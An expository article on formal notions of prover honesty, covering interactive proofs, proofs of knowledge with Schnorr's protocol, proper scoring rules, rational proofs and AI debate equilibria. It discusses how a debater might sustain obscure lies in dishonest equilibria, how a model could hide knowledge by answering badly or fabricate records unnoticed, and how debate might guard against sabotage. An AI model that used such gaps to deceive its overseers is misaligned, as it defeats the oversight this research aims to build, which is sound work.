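# Formal definitions of honesty for provers in interactive proofs and AI debate

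## Interactive proofs, debate and what they guarantee

An interactive proof is a procedure that lets a verifier with limited computing power check the claims of a far more powerful prover that it does not trust. The two exchange messages, with the verifier picking some of its questions at random, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. Theoretical computer scientists introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s, widening the notion of a mathematical proof, and cryptographers soon found uses for them. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have adapted the idea to help people supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check for themselves. One result is AI debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a human judge.

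### From written proofs to interactive ones

Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* explains the starting point with a fable. King Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that the interest in each couple is mutual. Merlin, who has unlimited intelligence but whom Arthur does not trust, sees at once that this is impossible. Checking every possible pairing would take Arthur longer than the lifetime of the universe, so Merlin points to 79 knights who between them care for only 78 ladies, and the court astronomer quickly confirms it. Arthur then demands a seating plan in which every knight gets on with both of his neighbours. Again none exists, but this time Merlin has no short evidence to show Arthur, and he ends up locked in a cave.

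The class NP consists of problems like the marriage problem, where every true claim has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of the input. Each claim has the form "x belongs to L", where x is a string of bits and L, the language, is the set of all inputs for which the right answer is yes. In the marriage problem, x records who likes whom, and L contains the records that allow no complete set of couples. We write L(x) = 1 if x belongs to L and L(x) = 0 if it does not. Here, a verdict is correct if it equals L(x), regardless of how anyone arrived at it.

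In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed a proof system that went beyond NP, and László Babai proposed another. Babai and Moran (1988) describe the two proposals as independent. Both let the verifier toss coins and exchange messages with the prover, and both tolerate a small risk of error. Babai's prover sees every toss, while the verifier of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff may keep the results secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that the two versions can establish exactly the same claims. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that interactive proofs cover only NP if the verifier tosses no coins.

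The formal definition goes back to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. Write P for the prover's program, which may use unlimited computing power, and V for the verifier's program, which runs in polynomial time. With the error bounds that are now customary, the pair (P, V) is an interactive proof system for L if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: if x is in L, then V accepts with probability at least 2/3 after talking to P.
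- Soundness: if x is not in L, then V accepts with probability at most 1/3 after talking to P\*, for every possible prover P\*.

The probabilities are taken over the coin tosses, not over the choice of x, so both conditions must hold for every input.

The exact error probabilities hardly matter, even when they are as high as one in three, because the verifier can run the protocol many times and go with the majority. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent events, the chance that the majority of 251 runs is wrong is less than one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues originally required much smaller errors, which shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the input length. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a study of proof systems whose parties are neural networks, requires only that the two error probabilities add up to less than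 1.

### A proof that two graphs differ

The standard example is a protocol by Goldreich and colleagues. A graph is a set of points together with lines that join some pairs of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. For example, four points and three lines can form a chain, in which no point touches more than two lines, or a star, in which the central point touches all three, so no renaming can turn the chain into the star. Deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic becomes hard when they have hundreds of points and no such obvious difference.

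If two large graphs are isomorphic, the prover can simply send the renaming, and the verifier checks it line by line. If they are not, then every one of the astronomically many renamings fails, and Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson knew of no short certificate that would establish this for every such pair. A conversation does the job instead. Both parties see the graphs G₀ and G₁, the prover claims that they are not isomorphic, and one round runs as follows:

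1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, renames the points of the chosen graph at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with 0 or 1, according to which of the two graphs H came from.
3. The verifier compares the reply with the coin. A single mismatch means rejection; if all the replies match, the verifier accepts.

If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can work out which. The prover answers correctly in every round, so the verifier accepts with probability 1, above the 2/3 required for completeness.

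Now suppose the claim is false and the graphs are isomorphic after all. A random renaming of G₀ then looks exactly like a random renaming of G₁: each possible H is equally likely to arise from either. H therefore carries no information about the coin, and the prover's reply matches it with probability 1/2. Unlimited computing power is no help, since there is nothing in the message to compute the answer from. Over 20 rounds the chance of getting away with the false claim is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. (In the original version the verifier sends all the renamed graphs in one message, and the bound is the same.)

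The argument holds regardless of the prover's speed, motives or inner workings. As Goldwasser and colleagues remark, the verifier has to trust only the randomness of its own coins. In this protocol it must also keep them secret, because a prover who saw them could repeat them back and convince the verifier that any two graphs are different. Goldreich and colleagues report that proof systems with no error on false claims exist only for problems in NP, so going beyond NP requires accepting some chance of error.

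### One honest prover and every other prover

Completeness concerns only one specified program, P, while soundness covers every program a prover could run. In the graph protocol, P is the instruction "find out which of the two graphs H is isomorphic to, and name it". A party that runs P is usually called the honest prover. Babai makes the same distinction for systems with several provers, where the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 for "honest provers" and at most 1/3 for "arbitrary provers".

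Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that the claim is true, because the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a small error probability, whatever the prover does. Rejection is weaker evidence that the claim is false, because the verifier reliably accepts a true claim only if the prover cooperates, and the prover may have been lazy, incompetent or malicious. For example, a prover that ignores H and replies at random will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier that a chain differs from a star, and no theorem rules this out.

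In this definition, "honest" is a label for the prover program that makes completeness hold, and that program has no task when the claim is false. This differs from ordinary honesty, which would require a prover facing two isomorphic graphs to admit that they are isomorphic. The protocol has no message for that, and Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly that the prover need not convince the verifier that the claim is false. To establish the opposite answer, the parties need a second protocol with its own honest prover. A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992 implies that such a protocol always exists.

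The two founding papers do not quite agree on which program the honest prover runs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff fix a particular machine and state completeness for it, while Babai and Moran use Merlin's chance of winning if he plays optimally. The difference doesn't affect which languages have proofs, because an optimal prover does at least as well as the fixed one, and an optimal strategy is itself a program one could fix. As accounts of honesty, however, the two differ, since the first treats honesty as following a specified program and the second treats it as succeeding in a game.

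### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned the game into a proposal for training AI systems. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, rather than every argument about every destination. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter. They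 also prove that, with an idealised judge, perfect play settles a very large class of questions.

The idealised judge is an efficient algorithm, but nobody has the code of human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a short question and returns 0 or 1. The parties can query the oracle but cannot see how it works. Its answers may be random, to allow for variation in human opinion, and it can also represent search results or sensor readings. For example, one could in principle decide whether a long contract is sound by asking a person about every passage and every step of the reasoning. In practice, the verifier can make only a handful of these queries, and the models rely on what they have learned about how people judge. The main theorems about single provers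 fail in general when the computation includes such an oracle, which is why debate uses two competing provers. The oracle also determines which answers count as correct, because L is now the set of questions for which a prescribed procedure with full access to human judgement returns yes. A debate can therefore be correct in the formal sense and still reproduce every mistake in those judgements.

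### Four meanings of honesty

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and each has an honest strategy. Completeness means that if the claim is true, honest Alice beats any opponent with at least some fixed probability above 1/2. Soundness means that if the claim is false, any opponent's chance of beating honest Bob is below some fixed level under 1/2. Soundness in an interactive proof holds against every prover without an honest prover's help, but in debate it requires an honest opponent, so much of what debate guarantees depends on how "honest" is defined.

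The literature uses "honest" in at least four senses. An honest prover may be one that follows the protocol, running the program its designer prescribed. It may be one that knows what it claims to know, so that someone with access to the prover could extract the evidence from it. In work on games and training, honesty often means the strategy that earns the highest reward, and the designer must choose rules under which that strategy is to tell the truth. Sometimes an honest answer is one that is correct, equal to L(x), however the prover reached it.

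A prover can satisfy one of these meanings without satisfying the others. One that guesses may be right without knowing anything, and a judge may reward one that plays to win for saying something false. The last meaning is the most demanding when a question is too hard for anyone involved, since a model that gives its sincere best guess can still be wrong. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked in *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research questions, whether honesty can have a formal definition weaker than correctness, so that a debate returns the model's real best guess when certainty isn't possible.

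## Honesty as following the protocol and as knowing what one claims

### The honest prover as a prescribed program

In the oldest and simplest sense, an honest prover runs the program that the protocol's designer wrote, which can be demanding. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design proofs in which a single AI model, with no opponent, convinces a verifier of the result of a long computation that consults human judgement. In the simplest version, the honest prover carries out the whole computation and records every question to the human-judgement oracle with its answer. It then joins a sub-protocol about whether the record leads to the output "yes", and sends the few entries that the verifier asks to see. The verifier asks the oracle those questions itself and compares the answers, and a further sub-protocol checks that they were the right questions. If the claim is true,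 this prover always convinces the verifier.

The definition of an honest prover does not refer to belief or intention. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) model a prover as an "interactive function", which assigns to each input and each conversation so far a probability distribution over the next message. If two provers have the same function, any theorem that holds for one holds for the other, even if one works out each reply and the other reads it from a table that somebody else prepared. The function also does not cover anything outside the conversation, so a person who follows the protocol exactly but lies about the result elsewhere is still an honest prover.

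### Four cases

If the two graphs really differ and the prover has the computing power to compare each renamed graph with both originals, it answers correctly in all 20 rounds of the graph protocol and the verifier accepts. The completeness guarantee covers only this case, in which the prover is both honest and right.

The formal definition of honesty differs from the ordinary one when the prover cannot do the computation. Suppose a mathematician plays the prover with a laptop. She searches for a renaming that turns one graph into the other, runs out of time, wrongly concludes that none exists, and offers to prove it. Her replies then match the verifier's coin only by chance, and the verifier rejects unless she guesses correctly 20 times in a row. In ordinary speech she has made an honest mistake. Formally she counts as an arbitrary prover, just as a fraud would, because the prescribed program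 has no task when the claim is false.

The designer could prescribe a strategy the prover is able to run, such as "search for an hour, then guess". Suppose that the graphs differ and that an hour suffices in nine rounds out of ten, independently of the other rounds. She then matches the coin with probability 0.95 per round, and in all 20 rounds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which is less than the 2/3 that completeness requires. A verifier who required only 15 matches out of 20 would accept her more than 99.9% of the time and would accept a false claim only about 2% of the time. But completeness has to hold for every pair of graphs, and for some pairs an hour may hardly ever be enough. For those pairs, she can follow her instructions perfectly and still fail to establish a true claim.

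Theorists usually assume that provers can settle the question themselves. Hammond and Adam-Day define a game between provers and verifiers so that any prover, if allowed to give the verdict itself, could do as well as the best possible play. Work on honest provers with limited computing power makes a similar assumption, since it deals with questions that those provers have time to settle.

Soundness is designed to catch dishonest provers. A fraud who has found the renaming and denies that it exists can only guess, so he has the same tiny chance of success as the mathematician who made the honest mistake. A verifier who wanted to forgive mistakes and punish lies could not tell from the replies which had occurred.

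A prover can also send false messages in support of a correct verdict. Chen and colleagues assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the prover first commits to its whole record by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, and the verifier then inspects entries at random. Suppose the record holds 10,000 judgements about a contract, the output can survive 100 wrong ones, and the verifier inspects 500. The contract is sound, but the prover skipped five questions and made up answers that happen to be wrong. The inspection misses all five with probability about 77%, in which case the verifier correctly accepts the contract. To make the verifier accept a bad contract, the prover would need more than 100 wrong entries, and the inspection would miss all of them with probability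 about 0.5%.

This approach works well for someone who only wants correct verdicts. It is crude as an account of honesty, since it puts the mathematician, the fraud and the prover that cut a harmless corner in the same class. The mathematician and the fraud differ in what they know, and cryptographers had their own reasons for wanting a definition of such knowledge.

### Knowledge as what an algorithm can extract

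Some proofs must show that the prover knows something, not only that a claim is true. Bellare and Goldreich give the example of a person logging in to a distant computer. At registration she multiplies two large random primes to get a number N, picks a secret number Y, and deposits N together with X, the remainder of Y² after division by N. To log in later, she has to show that she knows a square root of X modulo N. X has a square root whoever is at the keyboard, so the computer needs evidence that this particular user knows one, since accepting a proof that one exists would let anybody in.

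A prover knows a number w if an efficient algorithm with access to the prover can output w. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff suggested this idea, and Bellare and Goldreich turned it into a definition. Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, justifies it on the grounds that whatever can be extracted from a machine must somehow have been inside it. He also describes the difficulties it avoids. Without it, we would have to decide whether w must appear in the machine's memory at some point or whether it is enough for the program to encode w somehow, in which case it is unclear how anyone could tell that w is there.

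The definition starts from a relation R, a set of pairs (x, w) in which w is called a witness for x. In the login example, x consists of N and X, and w is a square root. Write p(x) for the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier V on input x. Then V is a knowledge verifier for R with knowledge error κ if two conditions hold:

- Non-triviality: some prover convinces V with certainty on every x that has a witness.
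- Validity: there are a constant c and a single algorithm K, the knowledge extractor, that work for every prover and every x that has a witness. Whenever p(x) > κ(x), K outputs a witness for x in an expected number of steps of at most |x|^c / (p(x) − κ(x)), where |x| is the length of x.

Unlike the verifier, the extractor can rewind the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and continue with a different message. Each reply from the prover counts as one step, however long the prover takes to compute it.

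The knowledge error κ is, roughly, the probability of convincing the verifier without knowing a witness. If κ is 1/8, the bound is about 1.14|x|^c for a prover that always succeeds, 8|x|^c for one that succeeds a quarter of the time, and 200|x|^c for one that succeeds 13% of the time. The definition requires nothing of a prover that succeeds with probability 1/8 or less.

This sliding scale was the main improvement on the definitions then in common use, which required extraction only from provers whose success rate stayed above some inverse power of the input length. Bellare and Goldreich show that this restriction left a gap in some security arguments. One such argument concerned a service that decrypts a message only for people who prove they already know its contents. To show that the service reveals nothing, the argument has to cover every prover that sometimes gets an answer, including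 those that rarely do.

Bellare and Goldreich make two further choices that matter for honesty. They put no limit on the prover's computing power, although some earlier authors had held that it makes no sense to speak of the knowledge of an unlimited machine. They also withhold the prover's private inputs and coin tosses from the extractor, because they want to capture only the knowledge that the conversation demonstrates, which may be much less than the prover knows.

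Validity applies only to inputs that have a witness, so a proof of knowledge need not be sound. This does no harm when the proof is used for logging in, because X always has a root. When false claims are possible, the designer has to prove soundness separately.

### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

Claus Schnorr devised the standard example in the late 1980s for use in smart cards. It uses modular arithmetic, here with modulus 23, so each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The successive powers of g = 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which the list repeats. The list has eleven entries, so 2 has order 11 and exponents can be calculated modulo 11.

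The prover's secret is the exponent w = 7, and its public value is h = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves the remainder 13. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method finds w from h on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time. One run goes as follows:

1. The prover picks r at random from 0 to 10 and sends a = 2ʳ. Here r = 4 and a = 16.
2. The verifier picks a challenge e at random from 0 to 7 and sends it.
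3. The prover replies with z = r + 7e modulo 11, and the verifier accepts if 2ᶻ equals a · 13ᵉ modulo 23.

Suppose the challenge is 3. The reply is 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11. The verifier computes 2³ = 8 and 16 · 13³ ≡ 16 · 12 = 192 ≡ 8 (mod 23), and accepts because the two values match. Because r is random, someone who doesn't know it cannot recover the secret, 7, from the reply.

The extractor now rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 16 and gives it the challenge 5 instead. The reply is 4 + 35 = 39, or 6 modulo 11, and this passes too, because 2⁶ and 16 · 13⁵ both equal 18. Dividing one equation by the other removes the 16 and leaves 2³⁻⁶ = 13³⁻⁵. Since 13 = 2ʷ, the exponents must satisfy −3 = −2w modulo 11, so

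w = (3 − 6)/(3 − 5) = 3/2 = 3 · 6 = 18 = 7 modulo 11.

Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 · 6 = 12 ≡ 1 (mod 11). The extractor has the secret, although the prover never sent it and the extractor never received r.

A prover that does not know the secret can prepare for one challenge. Suppose it guesses that the challenge will be 5. It chooses the reply 9 in advance and computes the first message that will make the check pass, which is 2⁹/13⁵ = 6/4 = 13 modulo 23. If the verifier sends 5, which happens with probability 1/8, the prover answers 9 and passes.

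Damgård proves that nobody can do better than this without knowing the secret. The argument uses a grid with a row for each random choice the prover might make and a column for each challenge. A cell is marked if the verifier accepts. With 11 rows and 8 columns, a prover that can answer only one challenge per row has at most 11 marks in 88 cells, which is 1/8. A twelfth mark would have to share a row with another, and two marks in one row reveal the secret.

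The extractor still has to find such a row. It tries cells at random until it hits a mark, then searches along that row for another. If the row has only one mark, this search would never end, so the extractor can stop after a while and start again. This works because more than half of all marks lie in rows at least half as full as the average. If the prover succeeds often enough for those rows to hold at least two marks each, the expected number of tries is proportional to 1/p(x). Damgård gives a separate search for provers whose success probability is barely above 1/8. With challenges of t bits, the knowledge error is 2⁻ᵗ. Bellare and Goldreich show that running a protocol m times in sequence also lowers the error, from κ to roughly κᵐ, so seven runs of the small protocol leave an error of about one in two million.

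Knowing the secret does not require running the prescribed program. Imagine a device that contains only the first message 16 and a table of the eight correct replies to it. It never picks a fresh r, so it is not an honest prover in the first sense, but it always convinces the verifier and the extractor gets 7 out of it. By the definition, the table knows the secret. This may sound odd, but anyone who got hold of the table could indeed work out the 7. (So could anyone who watched two of its runs with different challenges, which is why the real program picks a new r each time.)

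A prover can also follow its program and still fabricate part of the conversation. Damgård describes a protocol for showing that one knows the exponent of at least one of two public values without revealing which. The honest prover conducts a genuine run for the value whose exponent it knows and forges a run for the other, again by choosing the challenge first. The verifier supplies a single number, which the prover may split into two challenges as it likes, so it can forge one run but not both. The protocol requires this forgery, and the prover's claim to know an exponent is still true.

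### Extraction from a language model

Rewinding carries over easily to language models. A language model assigns a probability distribution to the next piece of text given the text so far, which makes it an interactive function in Bellare and Goldreich's sense. If the system keeps no memory outside the conversation, anyone who runs the model can return to an earlier point and ask a different question, as often as they like. They can also fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, or draw new ones each time. In *On Probabilistic versus Deterministic Provers in the Definition of Proofs Of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich point out that definitions covering all randomised provers differ from definitions covering only deterministic ones. They also show how to bridge the gap in all natural cases, including claims in NP, so random sampling is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

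The relation R is a much bigger obstacle to applying this definition to language models. In Schnorr's protocol, one can test any candidate for the secret by computing a single power of 2. A claim such as "this contract protects the tenant" has no agreed set of strings that count as witnesses, and without R an extractor has nothing to output. Some claims made by language models do have witnesses, such as claims to have the factors of a large number, a program that passes a fixed set of tests, or a proof that a computer can check line by line.

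Chen and colleagues show how far this can extend towards human judgement. In the protocol with the cryptographic fingerprint, the prover demonstrates that it knows a record which matches the fingerprint and leads to the output "yes" when the record's answers replace the oracle's. Both conditions can be checked by ordinary computation, so R is well defined and an extractor can recover the record. Human judgement is needed only afterwards, when the verifier compares a sample of the entries with the oracle. But the prover that made up five answers also passes the knowledge test, because it knows its record, including the fabricated entries.

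Schnorr's extractor also relies on algebra that doesn't apply to a language model's answers. The extractor can compute the exponent from any prover's replies to two different challenges. No theorem lets an experimenter recover the evidence behind a model's claim from its answers to two follow-up questions, which may be consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant to each other. Extraction from a model is therefore an experiment, and it may fail simply because the experimenter asked the wrong questions.

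Even so, there is a good case for using extraction to test what a model knows. The test doesn't require a theory of machine belief or knowledge of where a network stores facts, and it doesn't rely on what the model says about itself. It also separates knowledge from luck. If someone recovers the factors of a 600-digit number by rewinding a model and combining its replies, and could not have found them otherwise, then the information came from the model.

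The condition "could not have found them otherwise" matters because an extractor may do some computing of its own, and it can solve an easy problem without the prover. With modulus 23, anyone can find the 7 by trying eleven exponents, so recovering it is not evidence that the prover knows it. Similarly, when a researcher gets the right answer out of a model by asking leading questions or training it further on similar answers, some of the knowledge may have come from the researcher. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor is one fixed algorithm that receives only x and access to the prover. The closest practical equivalent is a control experiment that applies the same method to a weaker model, or to no model, to see whether it still produces the answer.

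The strongest objection to this test is that a prover may know something even when nothing can be extracted from it. The definition guarantees extraction only from a prover that convinces the verifier, so it can't expose a model that hides what it knows by answering badly. Some knowledge also comes without a witness. If two graphs are isomorphic, the renaming of vertices that turns one into the other is a witness, and Bellare and Goldreich describe a protocol for proving that one knows it. For graphs that aren't isomorphic, nobody knows of a general counterpart to this witness. A prover could tell such graphs apart a thousand times without a mistake and still have no witness to provide, but it would be strange to conclude that it doesn't know they are different.

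If we respond by loosening R so that any argument a careful reader finds convincing counts as a witness, a model trained on a great deal of human writing could often pass the test for knowing both a claim and its opposite, because it can often produce a convincing argument for each. This cannot happen in Schnorr's protocol, because only one exponent from 0 to 10 fits the public value.

Extraction therefore works best for claims that are hard to establish but easy to check, where a positive result is close to conclusive. It is much less useful for the guesses that AISI has in mind. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a bridge will last another fifty years. No string is a witness for that number, and if the bridge fell down next year, that would not show the estimate was dishonest. An extractor could recover the calculation behind the estimate, if there was one, but it could not establish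 that the model had reported its best estimate rather than a more convenient one.

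## Honesty as the best-rewarded strategy

An extractor cannot establish that a model's reported 70% is its best estimate, but the right reward rule can ensure that the model gets the highest reward by reporting its best estimate. In this third sense, a prover is honest if it maximizes its reward under rules that reward the truth.

### Paying for a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the probability she reported and the actual outcome. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge will pass next month's inspection with probability 0.7. She reports a probability q and receives a reward of 1 − (y − q)², where y is 1 if the bridge passes and 0 if it fails. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses this formula, the quadratic scoring rule, to judge forecasting contests.

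If she reports 0.7, she receives 0.91 if the bridge passes and 0.51 if it fails, which by her own lights is worth 0.7 · 0.91 + 0.3 · 0.51 = 0.79. If she reports 1, she receives 1 or nothing, which is worth 0.70. For any belief p and report q, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when q = p. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected reward than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) describes a proper rule as one that "encourages You to be honest".

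Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the engineer receives 1 − |y − q| instead, reporting 0.7 is worth 0.58 on average and reporting 1 is still worth 0.70, so she should claim to be certain, even though her belief and motive are the same under both rules.

This kind of honesty is weaker than correctness, since the quadratic rule pays the engineer best for reporting what she believes, even if she has misread the drawings. It also depends on someone observing the outcome and on the forecaster caring about her average payment. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the classical rules assume an expert who maximises expected utility, where the utility is the score itself. If the engineer's satisfaction grew with the square root of the payment, she would do best to report about 0.65, because moving her report towards one half brings the two possible payments closer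 together.

### Buying the answer to a counting problem

In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) used scoring rules to pay a prover for answers to mathematical questions. In *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015) write that such a prover "may lie, but only to increase his payment", so it is neither obedient nor malicious.

The main example concerns a logical formula with n variables, each of which is true or false. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign these values, and the verifier wants to know how many of them make the formula true. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ assignments, far too many to try. The protocol has three steps:

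1. The prover sends a number y, which it claims is the count.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and evaluates the formula on it. Let b be 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
3. The verifier pays 2(1 − (b − q)²), where q = y/2ⁿ.

Azar and Micali write the payment differently, but their version simplifies to this one, which is twice the quadratic rule. The count is fixed, but the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula is also the probability that b will be 1. So asking for the count amounts to asking for a forecast of a random event that the verifier can produce.

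The formula "(A or B) and (B or C)" is true in the four cases where B is true and in the one where only A and C are true, so the count is 5 out of 8. On average, a prover earns 1.53125 if it reports 5 and 1.5 if it reports 6.

The verifier never checks the count, so nothing like soundness holds. A prover that sends a false number is not rejected and only earns less on average. In exchange, rational proofs can do more with a single message. Azar and Micali show that, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, one-round rational proofs can settle strictly more yes-or-no questions than ordinary one-round proofs. If the parties may exchange many messages, both kinds of proof can settle the same questions.

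Azar and Micali assume that the prover has unlimited computing power and therefore knows the count. A weaker prover that is unsure of the count can still work out its most profitable report. The probability it assigns to b = 1 is the average of the fractions it considers possible, so it should report that average (rounded to a whole number of assignments). The same payment rule therefore gets the exact answer from a strong prover and a best guess from a weak one. The verifier cannot tell which it has received, and Azar and Micali leave open whether anyone can distinguish an expert who knows the answer from one who lacks the computing power to find it.

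### The reward gap

A report that is wrong by one changes q by 1/2ⁿ, and the rule squares the error, so the expected loss is 2/4ⁿ. With three variables this is 1/32. With 100 variables it is about 10⁻⁶⁰, so a verifier would need a budget of more than 10⁵⁸ dollars to make the mistake cost the prover one cent. Such a small error can still matter, because a single assignment may decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy the formula.

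Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable*, measure this weakness by the reward gap, which they credit to earlier work by Guo and others. The reward gap Δ(n) is the smallest amount of expected reward that a prover can lose, compared with the honest prover, by always giving a wrong answer on an input of length n. A prover that gives a wrong answer with probability ε therefore loses at least ε · Δ(n). For the simpler task of counting the ones in a string of n bits, they calculate a gap of 2/n², or two millionths for 1,000 bits.

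The gap matters because finding the right answer takes effort. Suppose that 520 of the 1,000 bits are ones, and a lazy prover reports 500 without looking. It loses 2 · 0.02² = 0.0008, out of a maximum payment of 2. If the effort of reading the string outweighs that loss, the prover does better by guessing. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) presents protocols that reduce this incentive to guess. It uses a reversed scale, where a protocol has utility gap u if a wrong answer loses the prover more than 1/u of a budget of 1, so a smaller u means a larger guaranteed loss. The paper also shows that a rational proof can be turned into an ordinary interactive proof if the expected payments for true claims are far enough from those for false claims.

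In longer conversations, a prover may also be tempted to accept a small loss on one question to set up a larger gain on a later one. Azar and Micali prevent this by shrinking the later payments until their total is less than the smallest loss from lying now. This works for a perfectly rational prover, but it makes the later incentives even smaller.

### Two provers and one payoff table

The counting protocol works because the verifier can draw b for itself. For a question such as whether a long contract is sound, there may be no single random check whose result has the right probability. In debate, Alice's reward depends on how Bob responds, so her best-rewarded strategy depends on what we assume about him. Game theorists call such an assumption, together with the outcomes it selects, a solution concept.

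In an example debate, Alice can tell the truth, a crude lie that Bob can easily refute, or an obscure lie whose flaw he cannot find. Bob can challenge her or concede. The table gives Alice's payoff, and Bob's is its negative.

| Alice's strategy | Bob challenges | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 |
| Crude lie | −1 | 1 |
| Obscure lie | 0 | 1 |

Debate theorems draw on the following concepts:

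- A minimax strategy gives a player the best guaranteed payoff. Truth guarantees Alice 0, and so does the obscure lie. Bob's minimax strategy is to challenge, which holds Alice to 0.
- A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If the players may randomise, then in a two-player zero-sum game these are exactly the pairs of minimax strategies, and all of them give Alice the same payoff.
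- A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Truth is dominant for Alice, because no entry in its row is lower than another entry in the same column.
- In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then plays a best response to it. The leader chooses the strategy that pays best once the follower has responded. If Alice leads, Bob challenges whatever she does, so she may choose either truth or the obscure lie.
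- In an α-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than α by switching.

In some games, the outcome depends heavily on who commits first. In rock-paper-scissors, a leader who must commit to one move always loses, but a leader who can commit to choosing at random does not. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes Alice the leader because its proof constructs an honest Bob from whatever strategy Alice has already chosen. It is still an open question which of these concepts best describes AI systems. UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments, for example by sharing parts of their code, and that a standard concept may then be too narrow.

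### An honest equilibrium or only honest equilibria

In the table, truth paired with a challenge is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the obscure lie paired with a challenge. Truth is even a dominant strategy, but the dishonest equilibrium remains because dominance allows ties. A theorem that an honest equilibrium exists would therefore be true of this game but would not guarantee that Alice tells the truth.

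The same problem arises outside debate. Suppose a school pays two examiners whenever their grades for an essay agree. Careful grading by both is an equilibrium, but so is passing every essay unread, which takes less work and always produces agreement. Economists face such equilibria in peer prediction, the practice of scoring people's reports against one another. One remedy, as the title of *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) indicates, is to make truth-telling focal, so that players expect each other to choose it.

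A developer who trains debaters cannot rely on such expectations. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, and when truth and an obscure lie earn the same, the reward does not favour either. An argument that good performance in training implies honesty therefore needs the stronger statement, that every equilibrium is honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this into their definition of success: in every equilibrium of the game, Alice must answer almost all questions correctly. (They ask for correct answers, not merely sincere ones, and their theorem accordingly assumes that Alice has a strategy that can find them.)

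Since training is never perfect, the statement also has to cover approximate equilibria, where the reward gap matters again. Suppose Bob gets slightly better at finding flaws, so that the obscure lie earns −0.2 against a challenge instead of 0. Truth against a challenge is now the only exact equilibrium. But if α is 0.3, the obscure lie is still part of an approximate equilibrium, because Alice would gain only 0.2 by switching to the truth. If α is 0.01, she can still lie in at most about 5% of debates, since each lie lowers her reward by about 0.2 and her average loss may not exceed 0.01. This kind of guarantee limits the fraction of debates in which Alice lies to roughly α divided by the reward she loses per lie.

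Completeness gives a lower bound on an honest Alice's payoff, and soundness gives an upper bound on a dishonest Alice's. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the approximation allows, Alice cannot lie all the time in any equilibrium. A completeness theorem alone shows only that honesty can do well.

### Two requirements for a debate game

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might use such a game to argue that an AI research assistant will not sabotage its work. The game must meet two requirements, honesty and efficiency. Honesty means that both debaters are honest in the global equilibrium, where both play their best responses. Efficiency means that this also holds for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power, so that training can reach the equilibrium.

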